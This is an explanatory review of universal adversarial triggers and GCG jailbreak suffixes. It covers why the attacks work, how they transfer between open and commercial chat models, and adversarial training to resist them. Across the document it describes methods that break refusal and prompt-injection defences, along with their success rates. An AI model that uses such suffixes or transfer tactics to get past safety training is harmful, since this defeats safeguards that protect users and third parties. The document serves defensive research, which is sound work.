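Wallace and colleagues suspect that SNLI models rely mostly on word overlap between the premise and hypothesis to recognise entailment. A fixed trigger can't exploit this, because it would have to repeat words from a premise that changes every time. They didn't test this explanation directly. If they are right, a model can resist universal triggers for a label and still rely on a crude shortcut for it. To exploit that shortcut, an attacker would have to tailor the changes to each pair.

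### Reading comprehension and text generation

Word counts explain much less in SQuAD, where the model answers a question by picking words from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues calculated the PMI between the type of question and the four words on either side of each correct answer. "Because" had the highest PMI of any word before the answer to a "why" question, and it appears in the trigger for "why" questions. But "how" appears in a trigger for "who" questions, even though it is never among the four words before the answer to a "who" question in the data.

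For each question type, they then built 20 triggers by placing words with a high PMI around the same wrong answers as before, and kept the trigger with the highest average success across five models. The table shows how often the attacked model, BiDAF, gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer. The last column shows the results when they also cut every question down to its question word, such as "when?".

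| Question type | Wrong answer alone | Best high-PMI trigger | Trigger from the search | Trigger with the question cut to one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 96.0% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% | 100% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% | 100% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% | 100% |

For three of the four question types, adding high-PMI words to the wrong answer was barely more effective than using the wrong answer alone. The search evidently found something other than words that often occur near answers.

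Wallace and colleagues take the last column as evidence that the model selects answers by type. Given a "when" question, it selects text that resembles an answer to such a question, and the trigger matches very well. Earlier research had found that SQuAD models often give the same answer when the question is reduced to its question word.

The success rates of 96% to 100% show that the trigger makes the model rank one date above every other date in the paragraph. They don't show that the model has made a mistake, because if the whole question is "when?", "january 2014" is as good an answer as any other date. With the full question, the attack succeeds less than half the time, so the model must also be using some of the question's other words.

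The trigger words around the wrong answer matter more than the answer itself. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "new york" with "los angeles" and left the rest of the trigger alone, the success rate rose from 46.7% to 49.2%. Shuffling the surrounding words cut the average success rate from 31.6% to 1.7% for "why" questions, but only from 42.9% to 34.8% for "where" questions. BiDAF therefore seems to respond to particular arrangements of words as well as to the type of answer, and nobody has found a simple rule that describes these arrangements.

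The trigger that makes GPT-2 write racist text remains unexplained. Wallace and colleagues call it nonsensical. They found that GPT-2 still wrote extremely offensive text when they replaced the racial group named in the trigger with another, but they don't explain what the other tokens do. The PMI analysis doesn't apply here because it measures how strongly words are associated with labels, and GPT-2's training text has no labels.

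### What a suffix changes inside a chat model

Hu and colleagues make a similar distinction for chat models. They call a prompt data-specific if it is the kind of text that tends to come before a harmful reply in natural language, and model-specific if it is unlikely to come before one in general but draws one from a particular model. They classify GCG suffixes as model-specific, so counting words in the training data is unlikely to explain them. Researchers have instead looked at what happens inside the model.

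A model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. A direction in the space of these numbers can correspond to a concept. Ball and colleagues found the refusal direction by averaging the activations at the end of harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Earlier research had shown that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes it comply with harmful ones.

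Ball and colleagues then measured how far a suffix pushes a request away from refusal:

push = ⟨a, r⟩ − ⟨a′, r⟩

Here r is the refusal direction, a is the activation for the request alone, a′ is the activation for the request followed by the suffix, and the brackets stand for a dot product. The experiment used 100 suffixes made for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models, and each suffix was also tested on the other 99 requests.

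A larger push was associated with more success on all four models. Increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and by about 35 on Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was made for and the new request explained less than 5% of the variation in success. A suffix can therefore work again on a request quite unlike the original, which fits the idea of a general pattern.

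These are correlations, and the evidence that a larger push causes more success is modest. When Ball and colleagues changed GCG to favour suffixes with a larger push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting but fell to about 1% at the strongest settings.

The 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* examines how an adversarial suffix weakens refusal. It focuses on the eight attention heads (units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) that contribute most to the refusal direction. When an adversarial suffix was added to a harmful request, these heads contributed much less to refusal, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. Random suffixes didn't have this effect.

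Ben-Tov and colleagues then tested whether attention to the suffix causes the attack to succeed. In 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma2, they blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the few fixed markers at the end of the chat prompt, which close the user's turn and open the model's. Almost all the attacks failed. Blocking the flow from the suffix to other parts of the text had a much smaller effect.

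GCG optimises the suffix to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, but the suffix seems to do more than that. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote the agreeing words into the reply themselves and blocked the same flow again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed. The researchers also copied the attention outputs at the markers from successful attacks into failed attacks on the same requests, and most of the failed attacks then worked. These experiments are much stronger evidence that the flow causes attacks to succeed than a correlation would be.

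The researchers also measured the suffix's share of what attention adds at the last marker. If a is the total that attention adds in one layer, and s is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is ⟨s, a⟩ / ‖a‖². For example, if a is (2, 0) and s is (1.8, 0.5), the dominance is 3.6 / 4, or 0.9, and the rest of the prompt accounts for the remaining 0.1. GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including handwritten instructions to comply. In some layers, they accounted for almost all of the total, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing.

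Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. The relationship also held among attacks that the model refused, which counts against the possibility that high dominance is a result of the model complying and not a cause of it. A correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so dominance can't be all that makes a suffix universal.

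Ben-Tov and colleagues used the finding to build a defence that needs no training. It takes the contributions that the user's text makes to the markers, selects the 1% with the highest attention scores, and shrinks them to a tenth of their size. This cut the success rate of a set of attacks from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on a standard test of knowledge fell by no more than one percentage point. The attacks were developed against the unprotected models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it and searched for suffixes that avoid it.

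The account may apply only to adversarial text at the end of a prompt. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) used GCG to make prefixes, which come before the request. Prefixes worked on 60% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B and suffixes on 45%; for Llama-2-7B, the rates were 35% and 40%. When prefixes succeeded, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the harmful request, although some early layers attended more to the prefix.

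This doesn't contradict the work on suffixes, because Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the opening words of the reply, not from the markers before it. The difference may also arise because each token in these models can draw information only from earlier tokens. A prefix can therefore change how the model represents the request, while a suffix can't and has to compete with the request instead. If so, blocking attention to a suffix would protect against only one form of the attack.

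In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) tried to name the concepts that a suffix activates. They used pairs of short stories to find directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. They compared the model's activations just before its reply, with and without a GCG suffix. The suffixes moved the activations towards concepts such as "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure", even though the suffixes are unintelligible.

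When the researchers pushed the activations back during the reply, attacks became less harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-8B's average harm score dropped from 0.527 to 0.079, while Llama-3.1-8B started at 0.340 and ended at 0.201. Refusals of harmless requests stayed below 1%. Pushing in random directions also reduced Qwen's score, to 0.377, so about a third of the improvement on that model may come from disturbing a fragile attack in any way. Random directions made almost no difference on Llama. Scherbakov and colleagues also warn that a large shift along one direction can come from a related concept, so the names they give the shifts are best treated as approximate.

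### Instructions or surface patterns

A suffix could work because the model understands it as an instruction or a claim, or because certain words in a certain order push the answer one way, whatever they mean. Liu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations for Jev. Plain orders to give the wrong answer had no effect in 10,240 tests, but the universal suffixes, none of which gives an order, changed 46% of answers when the researchers ran them again.

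Shuffling the tokens or deleting the word for the negative answer brought the rate to zero, and deleting one ordinary word that makes no request brought it to 4%. An instruction should usually still work after a small change of wording, so these results favour the idea that the model responds to a surface pattern. Replacing the negative answer with its opposite also removed nearly all the effect, but this is weaker evidence, because a model that treated the suffix as true would react in the same way.

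Liu and colleagues added a warning to the trusted question, telling Jev to ignore any instructions inside the document. If the suffixes worked as instructions, the warning should have weakened them, but the number of changed answers rose from 122 to 155 out of 264. The warning happened to share some words with the suffixes. On three datasets, suffixes with one of those words deleted no longer worked alone, but with the warning in place they changed 30, 27 and 19 of 30 answers, apparently because the warning supplied the missing part of the pattern.

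However, the total combines two groups of datasets with different results. On five datasets, the warning raised the success rate to between 97% and 100%. On the other four, it cut the number of changed answers from 42 to 7, as expected if Jev had been treating those suffixes as instructions or claims. The suffixes for these four datasets also changed some answers when Jev chose between named options instead of judging a statement true or false, while the other five suffixes changed none.

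## Whether a trigger made on one model works on another

Researchers use "universal" in two senses. In the 2019 paper, a universal trigger works on almost any input to a given model. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024; since retitled) uses the word for a trigger that works on many different models. A trigger may be universal in the first sense but not the second, breaking one model on every input and having no effect on any other model.

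If triggers usually transfer between models, keeping a hardened model's weights secret gives little protection, because an attacker can search for a trigger on an open model and try it on the hardened one. Transfer also affects where developers can get triggers to train against. Searching on the model itself takes a lot of compute, so it would be easier to reuse triggers found on other models, but training a model on a trigger that has no effect on it does little to harden it.

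### Transfer among the 2019 models

On SNLI, Wallace and colleagues also tested the triggers from their two-model search on a third model that was not part of the search. This model used ELMo embeddings, which represent a word differently depending on the words around it. Each of the five best trigger words cut its accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to about 1% or less. The average drop was 90 points, compared with 89 for each of the models used in the search.

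One would expect this transfer if the triggers exploit patterns in the data. All three models were trained on SNLI, in which certain words go with certain labels, so all three learned the same misleading associations. Wallace and colleagues note that they attacked only models trained on the same dataset, and they leave triggers that work across datasets to future work.

Triggers transferred much less consistently in reading comprehension, where word counts also explain less. Wallace and colleagues made triggers on a BiDAF network and tried them on QANet, which has a different design, and on two versions of BiDAF, one with ELMo embeddings and one that reads words character by character. They then repeated the search on two BiDAF networks at once that differed only in their random starting weights. In the table, each arrow goes from the success rate of the trigger made on one network to that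 of the trigger made on two. For "why" questions, both searches found the same trigger.

| Question type | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | 48.3% → 34.4% | 21.9% → 28.9% | 4.2% → 7.3% | 15.4% → 33.5% |
| When | 44.0% → 39.4% | 20.8% → 25.1% | 31.4% → 24.8% | 18.0% → 18.4% |
| Where | 46.7% → 42.9% | 9.4% → 14.4% | 5.9% → 30.7% | 9.4% → 8.4% |

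Searching for triggers on two networks of the same design, instead of one, made them weaker on BiDAF itself and usually stronger on other models. The average success rate on the three unseen models roughly doubled for "who" and "where" questions but hardly changed for "when" questions. The second network therefore removed some, but not all, of the triggers' dependence on the quirks of a single network.

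Deleting tokens had a similar effect. Every deletion weakened the triggers on BiDAF, but some strengthened them on the ELMo version, where the success rate of the "why" trigger rose from 49.7% to 72.9% and that of the "where" trigger from 30.7% to 51.3%. Some tokens evidently helped only on BiDAF. But Wallace and colleagues chose the deletions by querying the ELMo model, so an attacker would need at least that much access to copy the result.

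The trigger for GPT-2 also worked on a larger version of the model, with 345 million weights. With the trigger, 58% of the larger model's samples were explicitly racist, compared with 63% of the original's, and the larger model's racist text was more fluent. Because these are two sizes of the same model, the result is weak evidence that triggers transfer to unrelated models.

### The claim for chat models

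Zou and colleagues made a much broader claim in 2023. They used GCG to find suffixes on small open models, then tried them on commercial chatbots whose weights they couldn't see. Two of the suffixes came from separate runs on two sizes of Vicuna. A third came from a run that also included two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. The table shows how often the chatbots complied with 388 harmful requests that the search hadn't used.

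| What followed the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

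The last row, which has the most striking figures, counts a request as broken if any of four suffixes worked on it, so it doesn't give the success rate of a single universal trigger. The fourth suffix is the other three joined together. No single suffix exceeded 37% on any chatbot except GPT-3.5, where the joined one reached 79.6%, and Claude 1, where the rate was only slightly above 37%. The PaLM-2 figures are also generous, because Zou and colleagues drew eight replies to each request and counted a success if any was harmful.

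Adding Guanaco to the search seems to have helped a lot against Claude 1 and hurt slightly against GPT-4. The combined search was run only once, so it is hard to know how much of this is luck.

A longer search doesn't necessarily improve transfer either. In the four-model run, transfer to the commercial chatbots improved during the first half of the search and then got worse, although the loss on the open models did not get worse. Zou and colleagues suspect overfitting, as Wallace and colleagues did with BiDAF.

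Zou and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about the high success rate on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it partly a copy of the model under attack. In image recognition, attacks were already known to transfer much better between a model and its copy than between independent models. They proposed testing this explanation by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether attacks on those chatbots improved.

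### The challenge from Meade and colleagues

Meade and colleagues tested transfer on 13 open models. They reran GCG on three of the combinations that Zou and colleagues had used: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. GCG makes random choices, so they optimised three triggers for each combination and reported the average. They measured the change in attack success rate (ASR):

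ΔASR = ASR with the trigger − ASR without it

If a model complies with 10% of harmful requests on their own and with 30% when the trigger follows them, the ΔASR is 20 points. Negative values count as zero. Subtracting the first rate matters for a model like Vicuna, which sometimes complies without any attack. Meade and colleagues also replaced Zou and colleagues' check for certain phrases with Llama-Guard, a model that classifies replies as harmful or not.

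Triggers from the Vicuna-only searches had some success on Guanaco-7B, and two of the three combinations gave triggers that worked to some extent on MPT-7B-Chat. The average ΔASR was exactly zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Meade and colleagues tested the triggers on the same 25 requests they had used in the search, so these failures were not due to new requests.

The developers of all three models used preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Other developers use only fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals. Meade and colleagues found that models trained only by fine-tuning were far easier to break. GCG found strong triggers for them within a few steps, and triggers from other models often worked on them.

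They also fine-tuned the base version of Llama2-7B, which has no safety training, on replies from the finished chat model. Across five sets of harmful requests without triggers, the fine-tuned model gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time, compared with 0% for the chat model and 1% for Starling-7B-β. Yet it was highly vulnerable to triggers. A low rate of harmful replies to plain requests is therefore poor evidence that a model can withstand an attack.

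It is less clear that preference training made the other models robust. Meta did much more safety work on Llama 2 than training it on a few hundred or a few thousand example refusals, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the kind of training from the effect of the amount.

Meade and colleagues then searched for triggers on the preference-trained models, using six single models and three pairs. These triggers didn't transfer consistently either, even between the two sizes of Llama 2. But many of them barely worked on the models they were made on, so they provide little evidence about whether effective triggers transfer. On Llama2-13B-Chat, the average ΔASR was 4 points, and two of the three triggers failed on every request despite up to 24 hours of searching.

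Meade and colleagues claim that most GCG runs fail to produce a trigger that works on most other models. They don't rule out transferable triggers for these models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, and they note that companies may have quietly patched their chatbots in the meantime.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Zou and colleagues reported the success rate when an attacker can try several suffixes, while Meade and colleagues averaged over runs. The best of several tries matters more to a developer worried about attackers, because trying another string takes almost no effort. The average is more useful to someone who plans to collect triggers in bulk for training.

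### What makes transfer more likely

In later work on when triggers transfer, Ball and colleagues found that transfer between two models can work better in one direction than the other. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5, which is easier to attack, than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama. Qwen's suffixes succeeded on Llama so rarely that Ball and colleagues could not link those successes to any factor in their statistical model. This fits the failure of Vicuna's triggers on Llama 2, since a trigger only has to be strong enough to beat the model it was made on.

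Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, examined all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open models, from 500 million to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to each of 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 attack prompts, and drew ten replies to each prompt. To measure how alike two models are, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each prompt, the 100 others that each model represented most similarly to it. The similarity score is the number of prompts that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either. If the lists always had 50 prompts in common, the score would be 50/150, about 0.33.

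A prompt that was strong on one model was more likely to work on another if the two models were similar. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, but no very similar pair showed weak transfer. Transfer here means how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts its success on the other, which isn't quite the same as how often attacks succeed.

They also ran a version of the test that Zou and colleagues had proposed. For three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. This made the models more similar, and attacks developed on the copy then transferred better to the original. The result supports the suspicion about Vicuna and ChatGPT. It is also a problem for companies that rely on keeping their weights secret, because anyone who can use a chatbot can collect the harmless replies needed to train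 a copy.

Such attacks may transfer easily between models only as text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks on a model's input with attacks that directly alter the numbers inside it. The internal attacks broke the language models they were built for but failed on others. Models share an input format, but each arranges its internal numbers differently. In models that handle images as well as text, internal attacks transferred when those arrangements were similar enough.

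Stronger search methods have raised success rates, mostly on old models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo for a universal suffix found on Vicuna, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Gemini. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports 69% on one set of requests to GPT-4 Turbo and 20% on another. These results are weak evidence about current chatbots, because developers replaced these models long ago and GPT-3.5 was the easiest target even in 2023.

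### Transfer to hardened models

An attacker may well have access to the ordinary version of a model even when the hardened version is secret. *Snare* (2026) tests this case with a defence that adds a small set of trained weights to an existing model. In three model families, suffixes found on either the original or the defended version almost never worked on the other after this modest amount of extra training.

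That protects well against someone who reuses old strings, but an attacker can also search for new ones on a model with similar defences. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents they read. The team found universal suffixes using a stand-in model, and these also worked on a separately released, defended model. Attack success rates in published tests of such defences had often been near zero. If many products use the same open defence, a weakness found in one may therefore let attackers break others whose models they have never seen.

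### Model-specific and data-specific attacks

The distinction that Hu and colleagues draw between data-specific and model-specific prompts is also an account of which attacks transfer. Let q(x) be the probability of a prompt x among the prompts that come before harmful text in natural language. Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the corresponding values according to two language models. A data-specific prompt, such as a harmful request reworded in the past tense, has a high q(x). Different models learn from much the same text, so they should roughly agree about it:

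q(x) ≈ p₁(x) ≈ p₂(x)

For a model-specific prompt, such as a GCG suffix, p₁(x) is higher than q(x). Hu and colleagues expect such a prompt to fail on other models, with p₁(x) much larger than p₂(x).

A trigger that exploits one model's mistakes won't transfer to another model if the two make different mistakes. But if both depart from natural language in the same way, one string can exploit both. This could easily happen when one model has learned from the other's replies, as Vicuna did from ChatGPT's. It is therefore only a rule of thumb that model-specific triggers don't transfer.

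To compare the two kinds, Hu and colleagues made attacks on Llama3-8B and tried them on five other models, including two hardened versions of Llama3-8B. They generated the natural prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in a gap anywhere in a text. They gave it a harmful reply and had it write a prompt that might have come before. These prompts transferred considerably better than GCG strings. The prompts also beat a method that randomly alters a request, such as by scrambling its words or changing its capitalization.

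Hu and colleagues take the better transfer as confirmation that the diffusion prompts are data-specific. This is somewhat circular, because being data-specific is also supposed to explain the transfer. A separate measurement of how natural the prompts are would strengthen the case. The comparison also used a single source model, and GCG strings can transfer better when the search uses several models at once.

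Hu and colleagues also tested which prompts are worth training on. For each harmful request, they generated 1,000 prompts with the diffusion model and ranked them by how likely they were to draw the harmful reply from the undefended model. They trained one copy on the 16 highest-ranked prompts per request and another on the 16 lowest-ranked, then compared the copies at equal levels of helpfulness. The copy trained on the highest-ranked prompts resisted 78% of new attacks of this kind, and the other resisted 39%. A copy trained on just one good prompt per request resisted 46%.

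Most triggers borrowed from other models probably don't work on the model being trained. A developer could test each one on that model before training and keep those that work, which takes far less compute than a new search. But the prompts in this experiment were natural text, so the result may not apply to gibberish strings.

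## How a model is trained against one attack for all inputs

Developers who train a model against attacks have to decide which kind to prepare it for. An attacker can tailor a change to each input or use a single trigger on every input. These two threats lead to different training objectives, and a model that does well against one can do badly against the other.

### The two objectives

Adversarial training usually prepares a model for tailored attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write its objective as:

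min_θ E_{(x,y)∼D} [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input with the correct label y, and δ is a change that the attacker picks from a set S of permitted changes. The loss L now measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct label, so the attacker wants it to be high. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The attacker finds the worst change for each input, E averages the resulting losses, and the trainer looks for the weights that minimize this average.

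For universal attacks, the maximum and the average swap places:

min_θ max_{δ∈S} E_{(x,y)∼D} [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker must now pick one δ for all inputs, and the trainer tries to lower the average loss under the δ that makes that loss highest.

For any given model, the worst universal loss never exceeds the worst per-input loss. To see why, take the most damaging universal change. On any one input, it does no more damage than the change that is worst for that particular input. Since this holds for every input, it also holds for the average. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) prove this in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* and add a lower limit. If S includes the option of changing nothing, then:

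loss on unaltered inputs ≤ worst universal loss ≤ worst per-input loss

### Two inputs and two triggers

A small example shows how much the two kinds of attack can differ. Suppose a classifier labels two film reviews correctly, and an attacker has two triggers. Trigger A makes the classifier mislabel the first review but not the second, and trigger B does the reverse. In the table, each error counts as a loss of 1.

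| Attack | Loss on review 1 | Loss on review 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger A on both | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trigger B on both | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The best trigger for each | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If two reviews each have a trigger that works only on that review, an attacker who can choose a trigger for each review succeeds every time, while one who must use the same trigger on both succeeds half the time. With 100 such reviews, the best universal attack would succeed on only 1% of them, while tailored attacks would still succeed on all of them.

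Robustness to universal attacks is a weaker requirement than robustness to attacks tailored to each input, and a model can meet the first without meeting the second. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier against universal perturbations. It labelled 91.8% of images correctly under a new universal attack, but only 17.2% under attacks tailored to each image.

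An attacker who can try several universal triggers on each input falls between the two extremes. In the example, an attacker with both A and B could make the model fail on both reviews without searching for new triggers. A model that resists each trigger on a list fairly well may therefore still fail often when an attacker can try the whole list.

Robustness to tailored attacks guarantees robustness to universal ones, but only if both attackers choose from the same set S. In practice, universal attacks often use larger changes. Shafahi and colleagues note that changing pixel values by 2 is often enough for a tailored attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, while universal attacks usually change them by up to 10. They knew of no ImageNet model that could resist tailored changes as large as 10.

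### How the method developed for images

Mądry and colleagues train against attacks tailored to each image by replacing each training image with an attacked version and then updating the weights as usual. They make the attacked version with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it goes beyond the permitted change. Each image needs only a few steps, but a universal pattern has to work on thousands of images, so finding one takes much longer. The early defences against universal attacks differ mainly in how they deal with this longer search.

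In the first attempt, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network on ten stored patterns for five passes through the ImageNet training data, but new patterns still fooled it on most images. The training also slightly raised its error rate on unaltered images. They had added each pattern at the minimum strength that would fool the network on a given image, because full strength led to more overfitting. Mummadi and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to patterns that stayed the same while its weights changed.

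Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, considered it infeasible to compute a new universal pattern for every batch of training images, because a universal pattern takes several orders of magnitude longer to compute than one tailored to a single image. They instead treated training as a game between a classifier and a "conman" who picks a pattern. They adapted fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves.

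Following this method exactly would require storing every past version of the network, which takes too much memory. Pérolat and colleagues kept only the current network and searched for new patterns against it. They kept all the old patterns, since each takes up no more space than one image. The network therefore trains on the original images and on copies altered by the patterns found so far. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, each round consisted of up to 10,000 training steps and a 20,000-step search, so the search still accounted for much of the computation.

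After each round, they tested the network on the newest pattern, which it hadn't yet trained on. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 16, the network was more accurate under attack than one trained normally or one trained on tailored attacks. Its accuracy on unaltered images was slightly below that of the normal network. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, they limited changes to 8, and accuracy under attack nearly matched accuracy on unaltered images. The method also improved robustness on ImageNet. They present all these results as graphs without exact figures, so the results are hard to compare with later work.

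### Cheaper ways to find the pattern

Shafahi and colleagues found a way to avoid starting each search from scratch. They keep one pattern throughout training and update it after every batch:

1. Add the current pattern to the images in the batch and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pattern, averaged over the batch.
3. Move each pixel value in the pattern up or down by a fixed amount, whichever raises the loss, and cut it back to the permitted limit.

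The pattern carries over from one batch to the next, so it keeps adapting while the network learns. This takes twice as much computation as normal training. Another version computes the gradients for the weights and the pattern in the same backward pass, which adds almost no computation. The table shows results for a modern type of network on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8, and for the older AlexNet on ImageNet, with changes of up to 10.

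| Data | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tailored attacks (PGD) | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Universal, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| ImageNet | Normal | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Universal | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| ImageNet | Universal, low-cost | 48.4% | 28.3% |

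On CIFAR-10, universal training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than 2 points, compared with about 8 for training on tailored attacks. This smaller drop is the main argument for the weaker objective. On ImageNet the drop was about 7 points, and the version that needs less computation was also much less robust there.

Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a pattern updated once per batch could keep up with the changing network. Their method, shared adversarial training, splits each batch into groups and computes a new pattern for each group. With groups of one, this is ordinary adversarial training. As the groups grow, each pattern has to work on more images, and the objective gets closer to the universal one.

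The inequality justifies this approach. Merging two groups can't help the attacker, who could already have used the same pattern on both. The worst loss therefore falls or stays the same as the groups grow, but it never drops below the worst universal loss. Training on large groups thus lowers an upper bound on the universal loss that is tighter than the bound from tailored attacks. The patterns need not work on images outside their group, so a few steps are enough to compute them.

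Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness as the smallest limit on pixel changes at which a universal pattern made the network mislabel 75% of images. For a normal network on CIFAR-10, this limit was 14.9 on a scale of 255. Training with groups of 64 raised it to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images, or to 44.1 with a drop in accuracy from 93.3% to about 90%. On 200 ImageNet classes, training with groups of 32 raised the limit from 8.4 to 25.6, while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.

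Ordinary adversarial training did nearly as well as the shared version on CIFAR-10, with a limit only about 5 lower at the same accuracy. Both beat stored patterns and fictitious play. They were also much faster, taking 189 seconds for each pass through the data, compared with 3,118 for stored patterns and 3,840 for fictitious play. Mummadi and colleagues didn't reproduce the fictitious-play experiment exactly, so its poor result may partly reflect their settings.

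Shafahi's and Mummadi's teams both also had to cap the attacker's loss. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attacker could raise the average loss by making the network extremely confident in a wrong answer on a few images while leaving the rest correct. With a cap, the attacker gains more by fooling the network on many images. Mummadi and colleagues set their cap so that the attacker gained nothing from pushing the probability of the correct label below 20%.

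### What universal training can give up

Concentrating on universal attacks in training can make a model worse at resisting tailored ones. Mummadi and colleagues trained two versions of a network that labels every pixel in photographs of streets. The attacker tried to make the network output a particular false scene. Both versions scored about 45% on a standard measure of accuracy, down from 49.3% before the training, but they resisted different attacks. The figures below are the smallest pixel changes the researchers found that fooled each version.

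| Training | Tailored attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 11 | 62.5 |
| Shared adversarial training | 5.9 | 111.7 |

Mummadi and colleagues suggest that this happens because the attacks work differently. A tailored change can add misleading shapes to an image and also remove details, for example by blurring the edges of a particular building. A universal pattern can't remove details from images the attacker hasn't seen, so it has to add strong shapes. A network trained on universal patterns mostly learns to ignore these added shapes.

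Later work tried to make the training patterns more varied. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, noticed that a universal pattern harms some classes much more than others, so they trained with a separate pattern for each class. The trainer has the labels needed to match patterns to images, but an attacker couldn't use the patterns this way without knowing the class of a new image. On CIFAR-10, this training raised a large network's accuracy under universal attack from 89.8% to 94.8%, and its accuracy on unaltered images slightly, from 94.4% to 94.9%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 71.8% to 74.0%, but accuracy on unaltered images was 77.1%, well below the normal network's 81.9%.

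A more recent method avoids computing universal patterns. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) found that a universal pattern tends to make a few units dominate the activity in a network's deeper layers. They altered training images to produce the same imbalance and trained the network to label them correctly. The method needs at most 5% of the original training data and no knowledge of which wrong label an attacker wants. Across seven networks, it cut the average attack success rate from 79.4% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 2 points.

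### What changes for text

Both objectives also apply to text, with the trigger t attached to the input instead of the pattern δ added to it. The set S might contain all three-word triggers that include no sentiment words. The inequality still holds because its proof uses nothing specific to images.

The image training methods that need little compute are harder to apply to text. Shafahi and colleagues can improve their pattern after every batch because each pixel value can move a set distance in the direction the gradient gives. A token can only be swapped for another token, and the gradient predicts the effect of a swap poorly, so the search has to test candidates by their true loss. With 20 candidates for each word of a three-word trigger, one round of the simplest search takes 60 forward passes over the batch, compared with one forward and one backward pass for a normal training step.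 A GCG search on a chat model takes far more passes, so some trainers alter the embeddings directly instead of searching for tokens.

The number of searches also grows with the number of labels. Wallace and colleagues needed one trigger to make positive reviews look negative and another for the reverse. A task with three labels has six possible changes from one label to another. Text triggers already resemble the class-wise patterns of Benz and colleagues, since each is made for inputs with a particular correct label.

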